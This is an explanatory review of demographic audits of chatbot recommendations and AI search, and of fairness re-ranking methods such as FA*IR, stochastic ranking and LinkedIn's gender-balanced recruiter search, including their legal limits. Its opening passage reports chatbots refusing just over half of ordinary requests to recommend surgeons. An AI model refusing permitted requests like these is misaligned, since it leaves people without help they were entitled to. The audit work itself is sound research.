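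Audits of recommendations for professionals have to check whether the people exist before counting their demographic traits. Haupt and colleagues asked chatbots 40,500 times to recommend orthopaedic surgeons in four US cities. According to Ibrahim and Zaki's summary, the chatbots refused just over half of the requests, and fewer than half of the recommendations the researchers coded were valid surgeons. The valid ones were disproportionately male and White. Parikh and colleagues also found many nonexistent providers and a gender skew when they audited recommendations of oculoplastic surgeons, who operate around the eyes.

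Most orthopaedic surgeons are men, so the natural yardstick for a chatbot's valid recommendations is the surgeons who practise in the same city.

A chatbot asked to recommend surgeons may invent some of them, which complicates counting the men and women in its answers. If the invented names are mostly male, the patient still gets the impression that surgeons are men, but no real surgeon gains a referral from those names. Auditors measuring impressions should therefore count every name, while those measuring lost business should count only real people.

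Ibrahim and Zaki's September 2026 audit measured the quality of recommended providers and how the results varied with city size. It did not measure anyone's gender, race or other demographic traits. Its design would still suit a demographic audit, because it tested the same model on the same prompts with web search on and off.

The pair asked for primary care doctors, hospitals, nursing homes and financial advisory firms in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas, and for restaurants in far fewer places. They used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b without search, and the proprietary gpt-5.6-terra both with and without search. For every category except restaurants, they looked up the recommended names in official registries. The shares that matched a provider in the right city were:

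| | Open-weight model, no search | Proprietary model, no search | Proprietary model, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 4% | 11% | 64% |
| Nursing homes | 0.06% | 33% | 71% |

Even the open-weight model's 4% match rate came from common names that happened to belong to real clinicians. The prompts asked for primary care, but only 11.4% of the matched doctors worked in that field, about the same as the 13.5% of all clinicians in the registry. When the proprietary model used search, 97.9% of its matched doctors worked in primary care.

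Web search also changed which providers the model recommended. Without it, the advisory firms named were up to 3.6 times as likely as registered firms in general to have disclosed misconduct, but with it they were less likely than average. Without search, recommendations of real providers were concentrated in the largest cities, while with search they were about equally common in large and smaller metropolitan areas. The demographic mix of recommended providers could shift just as much, so results from a chatbot without search may not hold for one with it.

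A demographic audit would need more careful matching rules. Ibrahim and Zaki dropped any name that matched more than one registry entry. That rule would probably exclude more doctors from communities where a few surnames are very common, such as Vietnamese Americans. To keep them in the count, the auditor would need other details, such as the practice address.

An audit on this scale is affordable. The 2,000 or so prompts cost $163 with search, or about 8 cents each. At that price, an auditor could test 20 groups with five phrasings and 100 runs of each for about $800. This estimate applies only to systems that sell automated access, so an audit of AI Overviews would also need software to collect Google's pages.

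### Language models that reorder documents

Language models are also used as rerankers. A fast search method finds several hundred documents, and the model then reorders them to put the most relevant first. The new order can determine what a person sees or what another model reads before it writes an answer. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (Samuel, Van Durme and Yang, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that language models used as rankers could show demographic biases. That study predates newer rerankers, which often write out a chain of reasoning before judging a document.

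Such reasoning could help a model detect that its results all come from one country, or it could produce a justification for prejudice. In a March 2026 paper, Samuel and colleagues compared three reasoning and three non-reasoning models on Wikipedia articles from the 2022 TREC Fair Ranking track. Each model reordered the top 500 articles for each query. The instructions did not mention fairness.

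The team scored the top ten articles with the attention-weighted distance, reversed so that 1 means a perfect match with the target. The target combined each group's share of the relevant articles with its share of the world's population. Every model's fairness score was between 0.33 and 0.35, with or without reasoning. Relevance scores varied much more, from about 0.25 for the weakest initial search to 1.00 in the best case. The fairness scores hardly changed even when the team supplied a list with highly relevant articles already at the top.

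An audit needs many queries because a single one can mislead. The average over all the queries shows no gain in fairness from reasoning, but one query about sailing and types of sailboat suggests that there was one. For that query, an older word-matching method put seven articles about American subjects in the top ten. The reasoning model Rank1 replaced most of them with general articles and articles about boats from places such as Indonesia, Palau and Portugal.

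Samuel and colleagues also tested whether the fairness scores before and after reranking were equivalent, and concluded that they were. But they counted any average difference smaller than 0.05 as equivalent, which is about 15% of a score of 0.34. They also report that fairness was 10% to 15% lower for the geography of an article's subject than for other attributes. Their test could therefore have missed a change about as large as a gap they treat as important. The scores barely changed, so reasoning is unlikely to have a large effect, but the test is weak evidence against a modest one.

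The low scores don't necessarily mean that the rankings were very unfair. Ten articles can't closely match a target spread over many regions, occupations and other categories, so even a good list may score far below 1. The team got the same overall result with the top 20.

This comparison can also miss discrimination that the swap tests used to audit résumé screening are designed to detect. A reranker could lower a page because it mentions a Nigerian author without changing the average mix of Wikipedia articles. To test for that, an auditor would swap the author's name or nationality and see whether the page's rank changed.

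### Demographic questions that the large audits leave open

The large audits of AI search in 2026 mostly studied where answers come from and whether their sources support them. Xu and colleagues broke Google's overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. They did not test whether claims about some groups were less reliable. An average can hide such a difference. If a tenth of the claims concerned poorly documented groups and 20% of those were unsupported, compared with 10% of the rest, the overall rate would still be 11%.

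The audit also found fewer overviews for politically sensitive topics. This doesn't show whether Google withholds answers about, say, transgender people or Muslims more often than about other groups. An auditor could find out by asking the same neutral question about each group and comparing answer rates. As with search suggestions, showing fewer answers about a group could remove ordinary information along with insults.

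Huang and colleagues compared AI search systems on 11,000 real queries. Social media and forums made up 13.4% of the sources in Google's ordinary results but only 0.1% of those cited by a version of GPT with web search. If members of a minority write about their lives mainly on such sites, an answer about them may rely almost entirely on what outsiders have written. The study did not check who wrote the sources. It also found that hedges such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were up to 60% less common in search-based answers than in those of a model without search. It did not establish whether stereotypes, like other claims, were stated with fewer hedges.

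On Reddit, Goyal and colleagues found that the AI search favoured comments that were already prominent and written in a formal, directive style. Comments describing personal experience were less likely to appear, and the summaries removed much of their first-person language. The team examined commenters' standing on the site, but not their gender or race. The system could disadvantage women, for example, if they answered questions from their own experience more often than men did.

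These audits also reveal little about whether the answer depends on who is asking. Xu and colleagues ran every search from Virginia with a fresh browser profile, so they could not see whether Google answers two people differently.

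## Re-ranking for fairness: methods, deployment and limits

When an audit finds that a ranking disadvantages a group, engineers can retrain the model that scores the results, or they can keep the scores and change the order afterwards, which is called re-ranking. Re-ranking is often easier because it works with any model and can be the last step before the results appear.

### Minimum numbers at every position

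The simplest methods set a minimum number of group members at every point in the list. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm of this kind for picking the top candidates from a large pool. The user names a protected group and chooses a target share, say half, and a significance level, say 0.1.

The algorithm then compares the list with a series of coin tosses. If a fair coin decided every place, unprotected candidates would take all of the first three places 12.5% of the time and all of the first four 6.25% of the time. Because 6.25% is below 10% and 12.5% is not, the list must include a protected candidate by position 4. By the same calculation, it must include two by position 7 and three by position 9.

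Each position is tested separately, so a top ten produced by fair coin tosses would break at least one of these minimums 12.9% of the time, not 10%. Longer lists would fail more often. Zehlike and colleagues correct for this by making each test more lenient. With a target of half, the significance level for each test falls from 0.1 to about 0.021 for a list of 100 and 0.010 for a list of 1,000.

The algorithm puts protected and other candidates in separate queues, each ordered by score. If the next place in the list has to go to a protected candidate to meet the minimum, the algorithm takes the best one left. Otherwise it takes the best remaining candidate from either queue. The order within each group never changes.

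These minimums are loose. The page of ten with women at positions 4, 6, 8 and 10 passes with a target of half, although the women get only 30.6% of the exposure with logarithmic weights. A minimum for the top ten as a whole is looser still. *Fairness in Aggregation* (2026) sets both a minimum and a maximum for each group among the top k candidates. Under such a rule, a page with women in only the last four places could meet a minimum of four, although the women would get 27.3% of the exposure.

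Zehlike and colleagues tested their algorithm on data from COMPAS, a tool used in parts of the United States to predict reoffending. African Americans were 51% of the people in the data, but 25% of the 1,000 with the lowest predicted risk. With a target of half, the algorithm raised their share to 46%. A standard measure of ranking quality fell by only 1.4%, but the person who lost most dropped 319 places. Quality measures give most weight to the top of the list, so large losses further down can have little effect on them.

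### Sharing places over repeated searches

Singh and Joachims use stochastic ranking, which draws the order from a probability distribution each time someone searches, so candidates can take turns near the top. Their method finds the distribution that serves searchers best while meeting a fairness rule.

Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that candidate i gets position j, uᵢ her relevance, and vⱼ the weight of the position. The method chooses the probabilities that maximize

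expected relevance = Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ × Pᵢⱼ × vⱼ

under these constraints:

- each candidate's probabilities add up to 1 across all positions
- each position's probabilities add up to 1 across all candidates
- every probability is between 0 and 1
- the chosen fairness rule holds, for example that women and men have equal average exposure

Every term is linear in the probabilities, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software can solve exactly.

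Suppose only two candidates match a search, a man with a relevance of 0.80 and a woman with 0.77, and second place gets 63% as much exposure as first. Equal exposure requires each candidate to come first in half of the searches, while exposure in proportion to relevance requires the man to come first in 54%.

With more candidates, the solution is a table of probabilities, which the system must turn into actual lists. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that any such table can be written as a weighted mixture of fixed rankings. For each search, the system picks one of these rankings at random, using the weights as probabilities. For the six job applicants in Singh and Joachims' example, a mixture of two rankings gives women and men equal average exposure.

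Equal exposure reduced relevance by only 0.4% in that example, because the applicants had nearly equal scores. If the women's scores were 0.01 to 0.03 and the men's about 0.8, the same rule would reduce relevance by about 22%.

The rule holds only on average over many draws. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search sees the same list. This makes the system less confusing, but a recruiter who fills a job using one search, even a repeated one, will see only one of the possible orders. Candidates for an unusual job may never benefit from the other draws. The method also becomes slow for long lists, because 1,000 candidates require a million probabilities.

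### Training a model with a fairness term

A model can also learn to rank fairly from the start. *A Tool For Fairness in Ranked Search Results* (2019) describes DELTR, which adds a penalty to the error that the model tries to minimize during training:

total loss = ranking error + γ × max(0, exposure of other candidates − exposure of protected candidates)²

A larger γ gives more weight to fairness. The penalty applies only when the protected group gets less exposure, and it depends only on the chance of being ranked first, so it does little to control the rest of the list.

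Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, extended the idea to every position. Their model gives each candidate a score and draws the list from the top down. The chance of being drawn next is proportional to e raised to the power of the score, so a candidate with a score of 2 comes ahead of one with a score of 1 in 73% of draws. During training, the system draws many lists and adjusts the model to favour those with a high value of

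relevance to searchers − λ × disparity in exposure

averaged over all the training searches. The disparity counts only cases where the group with more merit gets more exposure per unit of merit. The reverse can be unavoidable, because even irrelevant results have to go somewhere on the list.

Training can reduce a model's reliance on a misleading feature. If unbroken employment predicts little about performance but using it lowers women's scores, the model can learn to give it less weight, whereas re-ranking can only compensate for the scores it receives. Training helps in this way only if the data records merit fairly. If the data comes from recruiters who avoided people with career breaks, unbroken employment will appear to predict merit.

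Dinh, Kotary and Fioretto (2024), in *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages*, criticize both methods for controlling disparity only on average. In their comparison on a Yahoo dataset, both left some searches with unusually large disparities. With several groups, a penalty that adds up all the gaps can also fall while one group's position gets worse. Their method optimizes the list for each search as part of training, handles any number of groups, and avoids the linear program's computationally intensive step of splitting a table of probabilities into separate rankings.

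Evidence from hiring software in use shows that averages can hide adverse impact in individual positions. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on their group under US employment law standards. Earlier research that pooled a vendor's data had found little adverse impact. A fairness penalty averaged over thousands of searches could leave similar problems in individual jobs, although the algorithms in this study screened applicants rather than re-ranking search results.

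### LinkedIn's deployment

The best-documented use of re-ranking is in LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019), written by three LinkedIn employees, describes how the company limited the number of candidates of each gender in the first k places, for every k. If 40% of the candidates who match a search are women, the number of women in the first k places must be between 0.4 × k rounded down and 0.4 × k rounded up.

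The algorithm fills the list from the top. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate of that gender. Otherwise, it goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate whose gender has not reached its maximum.

This rule is stricter than the coin-toss test. It would move the women on the page of ten from positions 4, 6, 8 and 10 to positions 3, 5, 8 and 10. Their share of exposure would rise only from 30.6% to 32.8%, still well below their 40% share of the page, because each woman can still be placed in the lowest position the rule allows.

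The target is the gender mix among people who match the recruiter's criteria, so if few women match, the re-ranked list will also have few women.

In 2018, LinkedIn tested the algorithm for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters. A random half saw re-ranked results and the rest saw results in order of score.

| | Order by score | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches meeting the minimum at every position | 33% | 95% |
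| Average skew of the worse-off gender in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |

Skew is the logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the list to its target share, so zero means parity. The paper specifies natural logarithms, which would mean the worse-off gender went from about 77% of its target share to 99%. But a worked example in the paper gives a skew of −0.3 for a group at half its target, which is correct only for base-10 logarithms. If the test results also used base 10, the worse-off gender started at about 55% of its target share.

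The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates answered positively each changed by no more than about 1%, which was not statistically significant. LinkedIn then gave all recruiters the re-ranked results. The test is good evidence that re-ranking can make lists more representative without driving customers away. But the message counts are totals for both genders, so they don't show whether recruiters contacted or hired more women.

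Less is known about what happened later. In June 2021, MIT Technology Review described the system as still in use. Thier (2022), in *Corporate America is still too male*, reported that LinkedIn was adding "Diversity Nudges", which alert recruiters when the gender mix of a talent pool is unbalanced. Jain, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, describe a company framework that separates equal treatment by the AI from the goal of an equitable product. The framework might suggest a shift away from correcting rankings by gender, but it doesn't show that LinkedIn stopped using the algorithm.

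The most recent evidence comes from the outside audit by Behzad and colleagues, which used data from December 2024 to May 2025. In nearly all searches where the team could see most of the candidates, women were under-represented in the first 25 positions. The gap had almost vanished by about position 75.

LinkedIn's rule could produce some of this pattern. Because it rounds down, the number of women can fall almost one short of the target at any position in the ranking. That shortfall is up to 10 percentage points in the first ten places, but only about one point in the first 75. If women tended to have slightly lower scores, they would be slightly underrepresented near the top even with the algorithm running.

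But rounding can't explain the largest gaps. Once a list includes at least one woman, the rule keeps women's share above half of its target, so the skew stays above −0.69. In the 12 searches with the most complete data, Behzad and colleagues measured skews as low as about −1.5, which means women's share was 22% of its target. By the auditors' measurements, the lists did not follow the published rule, unless those values come from an adjustment for lists with no women, where the logarithm is undefined.

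LinkedIn may have changed or dropped the algorithm, or may not apply it to Recruiter Lite, the cheaper version that the team used. LinkedIn's gender labels may also differ from the team's, which were based mostly on first names and matched labels assigned by hand 95% of the time. The team never saw a diversity nudge. LinkedIn could settle this by repeating its 2018 measurements and publishing the results.

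### Whether Google's corrected results hold up

Google has not published a comparable account of how it increased the share of women in its image results for "CEO". In *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, Feng and Shah (2022) compared results for the names of professions with results for the same names plus a country, as in "CEO United States". Adding the country brought back a strong gender imbalance on Google, and the method also worked on Baidu, Yandex and the South Korean search engine Naver.

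The finding suggests that Google had improved the results for well-known queries without fixing the underlying problem. But part of the difference could arise because someone who types "CEO United States" may want pictures of actual American chief executives, most of whom are men, while "CEO" alone also suits stock photographs. An auditor could separate the two explanations by comparing each set of results with the people who hold the job in that country.

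Feng and Shah also proposed three re-ranking algorithms for image results. Such an algorithm works on whatever pictures a query returns, so engineers don't have to anticipate each wording. It can't help if the query returns hardly any pictures of women to move up.

### Whether employers choose differently

A higher position helps a candidate only if employers respond to it. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2021) asked online participants to act as employers and choose workers from lists based on real TaskRabbit data. The jobs were shopping, event staffing and help with moving house. Some participants saw lists reordered with LinkedIn's algorithm.

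Fairer rankings generally led participants to choose more women. The effect was weaker for moving jobs, where participants still preferred men even when women ranked higher. Re-ranking worked better when the women's profiles resembled those of the men they competed with.

Participants in such a study don't have to live with their choices, so real employers may behave differently. Still, the results make sense, because re-ranking can help women whom employers would hire if they noticed them, but it can do much less about an employer who notices them and chooses a man anyway. Hiding names and photographs, as Jobindex does, addresses that bias more directly.

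### Objections and replies

Moving anyone up the list for reasons other than relevance makes the list less relevant by the system's own measure. The loss is tiny when groups have similar scores, as the example of the six applicants shows, and LinkedIn's customers did not measurably change their behaviour after it re-ranked results. When scores differ a lot, equal exposure reduces relevance much more, and exposure in proportion to relevance usually reduces it less. The measured loss may also be larger than the real one, since few relevance scores are accurate enough to show that a candidate at 0.80 is better than one at 0.77. Still, one person can drop 319 places, so a company should check the largest individual losses as well as the average.

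Re-ranking also depends on group labels, and if these are wrong, reserved places can go to the wrong people, as happened with the chess players. Gender is easier to label than race. Behzad and colleagues report that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity. For the rest, LinkedIn estimates race as probabilities, adds these up in encrypted form and then discards them. This protects privacy and works for measuring disparities, but an algorithm that reserves places needs a label for each person. Some newer methods adjust for labelling errors, but only if the error rate is known.

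Methods that share exposure in proportion to relevance inherit any bias in the relevance scores. Requiring a minimum number of women in the results avoids comparing women's scores with men's, but the same scores still determine the order among the women. If the model penalizes career breaks, mothers will still rank below other women, who will take most of the reserved places.

*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) treats merit as uncertain and ties each candidate's chance of a place near the top to the probability that she deserves one. Two candidates whose scores are too close to separate would share the better position over repeated searches. This deals with imprecise scores, but not with scores that are wrong in the same direction for a whole group.

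A rule for one trait can fail to protect people who belong to several groups. For example, a list could meet its minimum for women with white women alone. Adding a minimum for every combination of traits has limited effect near the top of the list, because a small group's minimum there rounds down to zero. If Black women are 5% of the candidates, LinkedIn's type of rule requires none of them before position 20. For a group with a 10% target, the coin-toss test requires no members before position 22, and the correction for repeated tests moves that point further down the list.

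Geyik and colleagues also proved that LinkedIn's algorithm is guaranteed to meet all its minimums only when there are three groups or fewer. They offer a slower method that works for any number of groups, and *Fair Top-k Ranking with Multiple Protected Groups* (2024) extends the coin-toss approach to several groups. Neither method can fit eight small groups into the first five places, so the only way to show each group near the top is to rotate the order over repeated searches.

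The law may be the biggest obstacle to re-ranking in hiring. A re-ranker with gender minimums fails a swap test by design, because changing a candidate's gender can change her place. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act forbids employers and employment agencies from treating candidates differently because of race or sex. Since 1991 it has also forbidden them from altering the results of employment-related tests on those grounds. It is unclear whether a relevance score in a recruiter's search counts as such a test. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that members of majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard of proof. A man who lost a place because of a re-ranking rule could therefore sue on the same terms as a woman.

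European Union law leaves somewhat more room for preferential treatment. The EU's Court of Justice rejected an automatic preference for equally qualified women in *Kalanke* (1995), but in *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a preference that allowed exceptions after an individual assessment. An algorithm that assigns places by formula looks more like the rule in *Kalanke*, although that case concerned jobs rather than search results.

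Defenders of re-ranking can reply that LinkedIn's rule only matches the mix of people who meet the recruiter's criteria, and that recruiters can still contact anyone. Zehlike and colleagues intend their method for cases where a law or voluntary commitment already sets a target. For example, Spain requires women to make up at least 40% of political candidates in larger voting districts. A company without such a mandate can reduce its legal risk by looking for the features that cause a disparity and removing those that predict little about the job.
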